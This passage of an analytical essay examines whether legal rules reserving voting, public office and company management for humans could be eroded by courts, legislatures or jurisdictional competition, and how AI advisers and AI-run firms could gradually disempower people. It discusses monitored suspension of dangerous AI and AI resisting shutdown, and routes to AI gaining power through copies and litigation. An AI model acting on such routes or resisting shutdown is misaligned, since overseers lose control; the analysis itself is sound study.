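Thaler named a system called DABUS as the sole inventor on two American patent applications. A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit unanimously rejected them in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The patent statute calls an inventor an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and refers to inventors as "himself or herself" but never "itself". The court therefore saw no need to discuss what rights AI might have. It added that Thaler "does not (and cannot)" argue that a human-only rule for inventors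 is unconstitutional. But Thaler had relied on a clause that only gives Congress the power to grant patents, so this remark was not a considered ruling on equal rights.

Thaler's copyright case was harder because the statute does not define "author", but a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously ruled against him in March 2025, as Bomboy (2025) describes in *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*. The judges inferred the human requirement from other parts of the law. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Robots Are Coming—But They Still Can’t Register Copyright* lists some of their reasons, including that authors must be able to own property and that the length of copyright depends on the author's lifespan. The property argument would no longer apply if legislators let AI systems own things, so a law about business could weaken a human-only rule elsewhere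 without mentioning it.

The court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026 and gave no reasons. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court can still take up the question in another case.

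Thaler has also lost repeatedly in Britain. The Court of Appeal rejected his patent applications by two to one, according to Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal decides on whether DABUS is a patent inventor*. Even the dissenting judge agreed that an inventor must be a person, and disagreed only about what Thaler had to write on the form. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), all five UK Supreme Court judges held that an inventor must be a natural person. They stressed that they were interpreting the Patents Act 1977, not deciding whether inventions by AI should be patentable.

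Thaler then claimed to be the inventor himself. The High Court dismissed that claim in September 2025, according to IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025). In November the same judge refused permission to appeal in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), though Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. His lawyers had argued that the Human Rights Act required the court to interpret the patent statute in a way that preserved his property. The judge answered that Thaler would have those property rights only if he first complied with the statute. A court could reason similarly about a right to vote that exists only by statute.

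An Australian judge accepted the AI system DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but five appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision the following year. South Africa has granted a patent that names DABUS, although its patent office checks little more than whether the paperwork is in order.

Thaler's defeats are strong evidence that courts will enforce a human-only rule when the statute's wording or structure supports one, but they provide little evidence about whether such a rule would survive a constitutional challenge.

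### How companies gained constitutional rights

American companies have had much more success in court than elephants or machines that invent. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 mainly to protect people freed from slavery, forbids any state to deny a "person" the "equal protection of the laws". In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a railway used that clause to fight a tax. Before the lawyers argued the case, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices all thought the clause covered companies and did not want to hear arguments on that question. The court decided the case on another ground, but the court reporter printed Waite's remark in the summary above the opinion, and within three years the justices were citing the case as though it had settled the question.

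The Supreme Court later gave companies other rights. In 1906 it protected them against unreasonable searches but denied them the right to refuse to incriminate themselves. It protected their spending on referendum campaigns in 1978, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it let them spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Both of those decisions were five to four. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the court gave some private companies a right to religious exercise, but it based this on a statute, which Congress could change.

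In 1912 the scholar Charles Wallace Collins tried to identify every Fourteenth Amendment case that the Supreme Court had heard since 1868. According to the law professor Adam Winkler, Collins found 312 about the rights of companies and only 28 about the rights of African Americans. Companies gained equal protection through court rulings, without any legislature voting to give it to them. They could pay for case after case until they had the precedents they needed, and an AI-run company with enough money could do the same.

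Yet companies never won the right to vote for Congress or president through this litigation. The wording of the Constitution explains much of the difference. The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech" without naming a speaker, but the amendments on voting protect "citizens of the United States". In the 1978 case, the majority asked whether the speech deserved protection and largely avoided the question of whether a company has a right to speak. Companies count as citizens for a few purposes, such as deciding which court hears a lawsuit, but not for voting.

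Voting also differs from speech because a ballot exercises a share of public power, while a company's advertisement only gives voters something to consider or ignore. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that legislators who vote are using power that belongs to the people, not exercising a personal right to speak. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, wryly suggested that under the majority's reasoning, excluding companies from voting might violate the First Amendment. Murray Hill, a small public relations firm in Maryland, continued the joke by announcing that it would run for Congress, but officials would not let it register as a voter.

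### Suing for a place on the ballot

Suppose an AI system called Juno files to run for a state legislature whose members must be natural persons and citizens. The county clerk rejects the filing, and Juno sues in federal court, arguing that the rule denies it equal protection.

Juno's first problem is legal standing. In 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit brought in the name of Naruto, a macaque that had taken photographs of itself. The judges accepted that an animal can meet the Constitution's minimum requirements for a lawsuit, but found that the copyright statute does not authorise animals to sue. The usual statute for enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment is open only to a citizen or "other person", so Juno would have to prove that it was a person before it could sue under it. A company that owned Juno could sue more easily, and so could a human who wanted to vote for it. But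 the voter would have to explain why excluding AI candidates was a worse limit on voters' choices than the age and citizenship requirements that courts have long accepted.

A court would next have to consider what "person" means in the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. If a company brought the case, it would count as a person under *Santa Clara*. But the clause requires a state to treat similar cases alike, and the state does not let any company run for office. If Juno claimed to be a natural person, a state law denying AI personhood would not decide the matter, since a state cannot define a word in the federal Constitution. Precedent would still be discouraging. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the clause protects children born outside marriage because they "are humans, live, and have their being", and Juno is not human.

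Even if a court ruled that Juno was a person, Juno would still have to be a citizen to vote. On 10 May 1886, the Supreme Court decided *Santa Clara* and also ruled that the equal protection clause covered Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco who were not American citizens. Neither the laundry owners nor the railway in *Santa Clara* gained the vote. Congress decides who can be naturalised, so a court could not add AI systems on its own. The Constitution also makes citizens of people "born" in the United States, and a lawyer might argue that Juno was born in the Ohio data centre where it first ran. A judge would have to interpret the word very loosely to agree, but if one did, Juno could become a citizen without any legislature's approval.

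The court would then choose how strictly to examine the rule. Under the lenient test, *rational basis*, a law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and the state nearly always wins. Under *strict scrutiny*, which courts apply to racial discrimination, the rule must be carefully limited to achieving a compelling aim, and the state usually loses. Juno would ask for strict scrutiny by arguing that AI systems are a powerless minority. In 1985, however, the Supreme Court refused to give special scrutiny to laws about people with intellectual disabilities, despite a long history of cruelty towards them, because their disabilities could be relevant to many legitimate laws. AI systems differ from humans in ways that matter at least as much to elections, such as being easy to copy.

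Foreign residents may be a closer comparison. States normally face strict scrutiny if they discriminate against foreigners who live in the country lawfully. But the Supreme Court makes an exception for roles that are part of self-government, where the lenient test applies. Nobody doubts that a state may keep foreigners from voting or sitting in its legislature. The court has had more trouble with less prominent roles:

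| Role | Year | Could a state require citizenship? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most civil service jobs | 1973 | No | 8–1 |
| Lawyer | 1973 | No | 7–2 |
| Police officer | 1978 | Yes | 6–3 |
| Public school teacher | 1979 | Yes | 5–4 |
| Probation officer | 1982 | Yes | 5–4 |
| Notary | 1984 | No | 8–1 |

If courts treated AI persons like foreign residents, they would probably uphold the human-only rules for voters, legislators and judges. They would be more likely to strike down the rules for company directors and arbitrators, because a director of a warehouse company, for example, does not govern anyone. The ruling on lawyers could also affect who can become a judge in California, where joining the bar is one of the main routes to the job.

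The state would defend its rule with the arguments about copying, control by developers and the difficulty of undoing a mistake. Under the lenient test, any one of them should be enough. Under strict scrutiny, Juno could reply that the state should ban copying and retraining instead of excluding a candidate that nobody had copied or retrained. The state would have to show that it could not enforce such a ban. It might well succeed, but laws that face strict scrutiny rarely survive.

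Under existing law, Juno would almost certainly lose, because it would have to win on personhood and citizenship, and probably on the level of scrutiny too. The more realistic danger is that litigants win these points one at a time in lawsuits about other things, as the railways did.

### Rules in statutes and rules in constitutions

In the United States, a human-only rule is harder for courts to strike down the higher the law that contains it. A rule in a state statute could fall because it conflicts with the state's constitution, a federal statute or the federal Constitution. Moving the rule into the state's constitution, as Delaware's House Bill 430 would do for voting, removes only the risk of conflict with that constitution. In 1996, for example, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down an amendment to Colorado's constitution that barred laws protecting gay people from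 discrimination. The state's voters had approved the amendment, and the Court applied the lenient test. No court can strike down the federal Constitution's own requirement that the president be a natural-born citizen, although judges still decide what those words mean.

The state exclusion laws are ordinary statutes, and the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged one of them in court. That law, in Utah, bars the state's judges from recognising AI or animals as persons. According to The Regulatory Review, the case is pending and the group relies on the separation of powers, the principle that one branch of government may not take over the work of another. A victory would return the question of personhood to Utah's judges, but it would not make any AI system a person, and separate rules on who may vote or hold office would still apply.

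The difference between statutes and constitutions matters less in Britain, because courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If an Act conflicts with human rights, judges can interpret it in a way that respects those rights where its wording allows, or formally declare that it conflicts with them, but the Act remains in force until Parliament changes it.

Judges can also open a role by reinterpreting an old word, without striking anything down. Alexander and colleagues cite Canada's *Persons* case of 1929, in which five women asked whether the "qualified persons" whom the government could appoint to the Senate included women. Canada's Supreme Court said no. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, said yes, and the first woman joined the Senate a few months later.

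The 1929 Persons Case, which ruled that women could sit in the Canadian Senate, is the best precedent for opening public office to AI systems, but its timing weakens it. Canadian women had been able to vote in federal elections since 1918, and one had sat in the House of Commons since 1921. The judges removed an inconsistency that legislators had already created by admitting women to one chamber but not the other. If a legislature let AI systems vote in a minor local election, a later court would have a similar reason to open more important roles to them.

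### Balancing AI rights against human safety

If a court recognised some AI systems as natural persons, they would gain legal rights. AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that courts already know how to balance one person's rights against another's safety, and that American law would permit a compulsory off-switch.

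Their argument depends on the difference between suspending an AI system and deleting it. They expect AI persons to have a right to continue existing, comparable to a human's right to life. Deletion would infringe that right, but suspension would not, provided that someone stores the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and current state so that it can later resume. Suspension would infringe only the system's liberty, a weaker right that governments already restrict through quarantine and involuntary psychiatric care. A court would ask whether the restriction had a legitimate aim and was the mildest measure that would work. Suspension would easily meet that test if the alternative were a serious risk to human life.

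They propose roughly this procedure:

1. A monitoring AI without personhood detects signs of danger and suspends the system.
2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case, with an agent speaking for the suspended system.
3. The board restores the system or keeps it suspended, and either decision is open to appeal.
4. Further reviews follow at set intervals, in which the government may have to justify continuing the suspension.

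They think such guarantees could also improve safety, since an AI system that expects to wake up again has less reason to resist.

Alexander and Simon do not discuss voting or public office, and they leave AI citizenship aside, but parts of their argument support human-only rules. If a government may suspend an AI person to protect humans, it could presumably take the much milder step of keeping that AI out of parliament. Their examples of fundamental rights come from seven articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states. Those seven do not include the article on voting and public office, which applies only to citizens and allows reasonable restrictions.

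They also suggest that humans might deserve extra protection as a vulnerable group. A state could describe its reserved roles as that kind of protection. But the precedent they cite is rather weak support, since it concerned a blind student's access to a school and did not exclude anyone else.

Balancing could also work against the rules, because a court looking for the mildest effective measure will be suspicious of a total ban. Alexander and Simon suggest that only AI systems with a strong tendency to act morally, and the ability to keep promises, should qualify as natural persons. Any AI system that could bring such a case would then already have passed a test of good character, and the state would struggle to argue that it was too dangerous to hold office. The state's argument about copying would be stronger, because a million copies would outvote humans even if they were all honest and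 well behaved.

The review board would also open a new role to AI. Its members, some of them AI persons, would have a power much like a judge's over a question that matters greatly to human safety. Alexander and Simon do not say what share of the members would be AI. A legislature that adopted the plan could require a human majority, but AI persons might then challenge that requirement under the same balancing test.

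## Could legislatures or voters repeal the rules?

Even if no court strikes a human-only rule down, legislators can repeal it, and in some places voters can too. The difficulty depends mostly on what kind of law contains the rule. A minister could end some of these rules with a signature, while ending others would require the agreement of 38 American states.

### How hard each rule is to change

Some roles have no written rule to repeal. Since the US Constitution does not require federal judges to be human, a president who wanted an AI judge would need only a majority of senators, plus courts willing to let the appointment stand. The written rules run roughly from the easiest to change to the hardest:

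| Role or status | Where the rule is | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator in a domestic French case | Government decree | A new decree, with no vote in parliament |
| Judges' reasoning in the Philippines | The Supreme Court's own framework | A vote of the court |
| Voter, member of Parliament or company director in Britain | Act of Parliament | A simple majority in each House, though the Commons can usually override the Lords after about a year |
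| Legal person in Tennessee | State statute | A majority in each chamber and the governor's approval |
| Director of a Delaware corporation | State statute | Two-thirds of each chamber and the governor's approval |
| Voter in a Delaware town | Town charter | Two-thirds of each chamber and the governor's approval |
| Minister or member of parliament in Albania | National constitution | Two-thirds of parliament, or 94 of 140 members |
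| Judge in California | State constitution | A majority of voters, once the legislature or a petition has put the question on the ballot |
| Voter anywhere in Delaware, if House Bill 430 passes again | State constitution | Two-thirds of each chamber in two successive legislatures |
| President or member of Congress | US Constitution | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 of the 50 states |
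| Voter in Germany | A clause that no amendment may alter | A new constitution |

In Delaware, a town charter is usually harder to change than a state statute, because the state constitution requires approval by two-thirds of each chamber for laws on incorporation. That rule covers both town charters and the statute on corporations. In practice, it offers towns little protection. Seaford's plan to let companies vote passed the House as part of the budget deal, with seven more votes than it needed.

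In Delaware, creating a new kind of company that only an AI can manage would take fewer votes than letting an AI join the board of an ordinary corporation. The bill for AI-run companies needs three-fifths of each chamber, or 25 votes in the House and 13 in the Senate. Allowing an AI on an ordinary corporation's board would take 28 votes in the House and 14 in the Senate.

Even the strictest rules can depend on a word that an ordinary law defines. In the United States, only a constitutional amendment could remove the requirement that members of Congress be citizens, but Congress decides by simple majority who may become a citizen. Germany has the same weakness. Its constitution forbids amending the principle that all state authority comes from "the people". In 1990 its Constitutional Court held that this means German citizens, and struck down a state law that let some foreign residents vote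 in local elections. But the court also noted that legislators who wanted more residents to vote could make it easier to become a citizen, which takes an ordinary statute. A German court might well refuse to let a statute make AI systems citizens, because the same unamendable clause protects human dignity. No country appears to have an unamendable clause that expressly reserves a role for humans.

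High thresholds also make protections harder to adopt. If House Bill 430 becomes part of Delaware's constitution, 14 of the 41 representatives or 8 of the 21 senators could block its repeal. Until then, equally small groups can block the bill. People who want such a rule have reason to hurry, since it will be harder to pass once rich AI-run companies oppose it.

### How Parliament admitted Lionel de Rothschild

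Legislatures have opened political roles to excluded groups many times. Sometimes they did so without a straightforward repeal, as with the bar against Lionel de Rothschild, a Jewish banker.

Voters in the City of London elected Rothschild to the House of Commons in 1847. No law said that Jews could not sit there, but new members had to swear an oath that ended "upon the true faith of a Christian". The phrase came from older oaths aimed mainly at Catholics and supporters of the exiled Stuart kings. When Rothschild refused to say these words in 1850, the Commons decided that he could not take his seat. Another Jewish member, David Salomons, sat and voted anyway in 1851, and a court fined him £500.

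The House of Lords repeatedly rejected bills that the Commons had passed to admit Jews to Parliament. Rothschild's constituents kept re-electing him, but this had no effect because the Lords did not depend on their votes.

In 1858 the House of Lords gave way, though it still opposed admitting Jews to Parliament. The *Jews Relief Act 1858* allowed either House to resolve to let Jewish members omit the Christian words from the oath, for as long as the resolution stayed in force. The Lords could therefore keep excluding Jews from their own House while the Commons admitted them. According to The Rothschild Archive's *From Bank to Westminster*, the idea came from the Earl of Lucan, and Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader in the Commons, wanted to stop his own party's peers from blocking reform again. The peers were tired of the dispute and worried about their position if they kept opposing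 the elected chamber. In the same session, the Lords had sent the Commons a list of reasons for excluding Jews. NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* records that the Commons resolved it need not examine them, because the Lords had now provided a way to let Jews in.

Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official record for 26 July 1858, shows that the House changed the oath for Jewish members in a single day. Rothschild refused the oath and withdrew. Lord John Russell moved two resolutions, one stating that conscience prevented Rothschild from sitting and the other dropping the words he objected to for any Jewish member. The second passed by 69 votes to 37, in a House of more than 650 members. Rothschild then returned and took the oath on the Old Testament. Several members complained that they had been given no notice of the vote.

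The first fix was fragile. According to Hansard, Russell had to move the same resolutions again in June 1859, after a general election. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Acts of Parliament Relating to the Jews of England*, an 1860 Act amended the arrangement and a later Act removed the Christian words from the oath altogether. Opening one role also did not immediately open the rest, because the 1858 Act kept Jews out of certain other offices.

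For human-only rules, the most worrying part of this story is that a rule can be undone through whichever body is most easily persuaded to grant exceptions. The Lords let the Commons decide whether to admit Jews, and the Commons already had the votes, so supporters did not need to convince a majority of the Lords that Jews belonged in Parliament. The waiver power in Delaware's draft bill is similar. Six committee members might be able to set aside the human-director rule, which legislators need two-thirds of both chambers to change. A court might hold that legislators cannot avoid the two-thirds requirement this way.

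Rothschild's exclusion resembles that of AI systems in other ways. In both cases the barrier was a condition written with someone else in mind. Some defenders of each exclusion have made religious arguments. In 1858 one member told the Commons that a Christian legislature should be "wholly Christian", and AI Frontiers reports that Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, relies on the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Rothschild also had money and powerful allies, as a large AI company would.

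The differences between Rothschild's case and that of AI are greater than the similarities. Rothschild was a human being with the same interests in British law as any other member, and the argument against seating him now looks like plain prejudice. People still dispute whether an AI system has interests at all.

No one could copy Rothschild either. His brother joined him in the Commons a year later and his son in 1865, so the family took seven years to gain three seats, and each member had to win his own election. One AI model could stand in all 650 of today's constituencies at once. Because the number of seats is fixed, copies could not swamp the Commons as they could swamp an electorate, but a model that won 326 seats would have a majority on its own.

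Parliament could also have reversed its decision. Russell accepted that anyone might move to rescind the resolution, though he hoped nobody would. A House with one Jewish member, or ten, could easily have rescinded it, but an electorate dominated by AI copies would find it much harder to reverse a decision to let AIs vote.

### When one permissive state is enough

A state that keeps its human-only rule for companies may still have companies operating there that do not follow it. American courts normally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its *internal affairs*, such as who may manage it and what its managers owe its owners. A Delaware company with offices in Nashville therefore follows Delaware's rules on directors, not Tennessee's.

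This lets founders choose the law they prefer, and strict states lose business as a result. New Jersey was the most popular state for large American companies to register in until 1913, when it tightened its company law under Governor Woodrow Wilson. Many businesses then chose Delaware instead. New Jersey undid most of the changes within a few years, but the business did not come back. Delaware now has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn, and it would have reason to fear a similar loss if another state allowed AI-run companies first.

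Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present this kind of spread as a success. They compare the AIC with the series LLC, which divides one company into separately protected parts, and the public benefit corporation, which pursues a social purpose as well as profit. Both met opposition at first but later spread widely.

Businesses in the EU can also avoid some of one country's company rules by forming in another. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register a branch of Centros, a British company that did no business in Britain. Its Danish owners had formed it there to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. Germany's rule that managing directors be human would likewise do little to stop a business from forming in another EU country with a looser rule and opening a German branch.

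Tennessee would probably have to recognise a Delaware AIC for most purposes, because its exclusion law does not change the legal personhood of companies. State LLC laws commonly let the law of an outside company's home state govern its management, and forbid officials to refuse to register the company because that law differs from their own. An AIC might not fit the definition of an LLC, and Tennessee could refuse to register it on that ground. But an unregistered company usually loses only the right to sue in the state's courts until it registers, and its contracts remain valid.

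It would also be awkward for Tennessee to object. Quinn notes that several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software. Tennessee does so under a 2022 law that lets some LLCs hand part of their management to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

If Tennessee wanted to keep AIC-run businesses out, it could require any company operating in the state to have a human manager. An excluded company would argue that the law violates the Constitution's limits on how much states can burden trade with other states. Tennessee would have a fair chance of winning if the rule applied equally to its own companies. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

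This kind of competition affects political roles much less. If Delaware let AI systems vote, Tennessee would not have to accept AI ballots. Judges are an intermediate case, because American states must generally enforce each other's judgments, so a ruling by an AI judge in one state could bind the losing party in another. Arbitration is the most exposed, because if even one country allowed AI arbitrators, courts in most of the world might have to consider their awards.

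### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state law on matters within its powers, including interstate commerce. It could create a national charter for AI-run companies, as it did for banks in the nineteenth century, and no state could then keep those companies out merely because an AI managed them. Congress could also forbid Delaware's experiment, and James Comer's inquiry into the AIC, which TechSpot reported in October, is a sign that it might.

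Recent federal efforts on AI have mostly been attempts to weaken state rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. An order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A definition of "person" is a less obvious target than a rule on how companies build AI. A bill proposed in 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend certain state AI laws for three years. The Senate rejected a similar plan in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

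State rules on who can hold state office have extra protection from federal law. In 1991 the Supreme Court let Missouri force its judges to retire at 70, despite a federal law against age discrimination, because Congress had not made it unmistakably clear that the law covered judges. By the same reasoning, a vaguely worded federal law in favour of AI would probably not let AI systems serve as state judges or legislators, though it could easily override a state's human-only rule for company managers.

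### What the public thinks

Repeal would be easier if voters wanted it, but most Americans are currently wary of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But neither question was about who should hold power, and surveys closer to that subject are older.

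The Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed 3,500 US adults in three rounds in 2021 and 2023. By 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71 percent agreed that it should be treated with respect. But 69 percent wanted to ban sentient AI. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter found slightly less support in a 2021 survey of 1,061 US adults. They asked people to suppose that an AI could feel pleasure and pain, then asked whether it should have personhood or be able to sue. About a third said yes in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included companies, animals and people in the far future.

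People responded very differently to a question about government, also asked in 2021. IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of people in Britain and 60 percent in the United States were against.

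Many of those who said yes may only have been expressing contempt for politicians, and their answers had no consequences. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed a lot since. Even so, few people want to give AI rights for its own sake, and the contrast suggests that many more might give it power if they thought it would govern them better. If pressure for repeal came from them, opponents who had prepared only to argue against AI rights would be making the wrong case.

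Pollsters seem to have rarely asked whether AI systems should vote. If support were close to the 38 percent for AI legal rights, it would fall short of a majority in any referendum and far short of what a constitutional amendment needs. But a legislature that can act by simple majority does not have to wait for public support, as the Commons showed in 1858.

### The dispute among AI companies

AI companies have the money to campaign for repeal, so it matters whether their leaders would want repeal. In November 2026 several of these leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

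The argument began with a report by the news site Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It said that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to AI systems and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they decide worse than a machine would. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by principles derived from human values.

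Rivals took the other side without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

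Amodei replied the same day that he does not want people to surrender their free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei.

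Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose government by AI, and none of them calls for AI voters or officials in the remarks quoted above. But they risk little by saying this, since no law yet forces them to choose between human control and profit.

Amodei's defence depends on a distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is much less clear for government work than for driving, because writing a judgment or choosing the winner of a public tender is both a task and an act of government. A company could sincerely oppose AI rule while selling software that does most of a judge's or minister's work, without needing any rule to be repealed.

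Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries more about people resigning themselves to AI rule than about their being enthusiastic for it. In October, Ball told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will increasingly control companies and governing bodies. Ball said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus and developed the argument in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). If legislators came to share the intuition, they would see little point in assembling a two-thirds majority for a rule they expected to fall, which would make its fall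 more likely.

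## What human-only rules leave unprotected

The third and fourth premises of the protective argument are that the reserved roles control things that matter and that the people in them use that control for humans at large. Either premise could be false even if courts and legislators kept every human-only rule and every voter, judge and member of parliament was human.

### Formal and real authority

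An official who knows a file well often decides it in practice, even though a minister signs it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. They attribute the gap between the two to differences in information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less about the options will usually approve the subordinate's recommendation for fear of choosing something worse. They observe that even a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Overload and urgency widen the gap, and both tend to be common in public office.

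In their model, the boss finds out what every option is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks the best option, which is worth B to the boss. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the subordinate's favourite. That is worth αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before counting the effort of finding things out, the boss can expect

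E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If a minister understands one proposal in ten and an AI adviser understands 95 percent of them, the adviser has real authority over 85.5 percent of the decisions (0.9 × 0.95). If the adviser's preferred choices give the minister, on average, 90 percent of the benefit of the minister's own best choices, the minister still gets 87 percent of what a fully informed minister would get. If they give only 30 percent, the minister gets 36 percent. An AI adviser has no career to advance, but its developer may have trained it, deliberately or not, to prefer some outcomes over others.

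Better advice also gives the minister less reason to check it. In the model, the minister gains (1 − eα) × B on average from understanding a proposal. With α at 0.9, the gain is 55 percent of B if the adviser understands half the proposals, and 10 percent if it understands all of them. An overworked minister would sensibly stop reading most files. But the minister has to guess α, and reading the files is one of the few ways to find out that the guess was too high.

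*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and according to a history quoted in the paper, their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's. The emperor kept the final say throughout. Niu thinks AI systems that search, rank and summarise documents for officials occupy a similar position. Unlike the eunuchs, software may have no ambitions of its own, but a ruler who sees only a selection of the reports still depends on whoever or whatever selects them.

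Human office-holders already rely on AI advice, though nobody knows how heavily. In summer 2026, an aide to the American congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House guidance forbids using AI to finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked could name a case of enforcement. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has spoken of using chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking, yet his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he does not use them in his official capacity (*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*). Such advice may be hard to resist. Dakota Free Press (2026) cites an experiment with 359 people in which those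 who consulted a chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 percent. A legislator has more at stake than a volunteer but less time per question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what a human reviewer needs for approval to mean much: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

### A simple model of human influence

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *s* be the share of important decisions that people make in reserved roles, *k* the part of those that humans really decide, and *r* the human resource share. Then

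human influence = s × k + (1 − s) × r.

The second term assumes that people's influence outside the reserved roles is proportional to their resources, which is roughly what the strategy-stealing assumption implies.

| Situation | s | k | r | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans hold most resources | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Humans lose most resources | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Decisions also leave the reserved roles | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
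| Office-holders also lose real authority | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Without reserved roles, resources would decide everything and human influence would equal r, so the rules add s × (k − r). They add nothing in the first row, 0.40 in the second and only 0.08 in the last. The rules therefore look pointless while people are rich, and may have lost most of their value by the time people need them.

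The model treats s, k and r as independent, but they surely aren't. AI-run companies with most of the money could lobby to move decisions out of reserved roles, which would lower s, or supply the advice that office-holders depend on, which would lower k. In humans' favour, a parliament with real authority can tax AI-held wealth and so raise r. A single vote to do so could matter more than ten thousand others, which a model based on shares of decisions can't capture well.

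It also counts humans as a single group, so a society where one human dictator owned everything and made every decision would get the maximum score of 1. And it measures who decides, but not how well people live. If α were close to 1 for the AI systems that actually made the decisions, people might be content with a low k, at least until those systems changed.

### Property and contracts

The rules on voting and public office do not restrict who may own property. If the law allows AI-run companies, they can buy farmland, power stations or newspapers without any voter's approval. Human judges would then have to protect those purchases, because property law applies to whoever owns the property.

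Suppose a farmer can afford to pay $1,000 a year to rent a hectare, and an AI-run company offers $5,000 to build a data centre there. Most landowners would take the higher offer. If this happened across a region, food would become more expensive even though nobody had broken a law or taken anything from anyone. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Competition for land, energy and raw materials is one way the first can lead to the second.

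People would also lose influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 percent of American GDP, so firms mostly earn money by supplying what people want. A household with little income has little influence over what firms produce, even if its members can vote.

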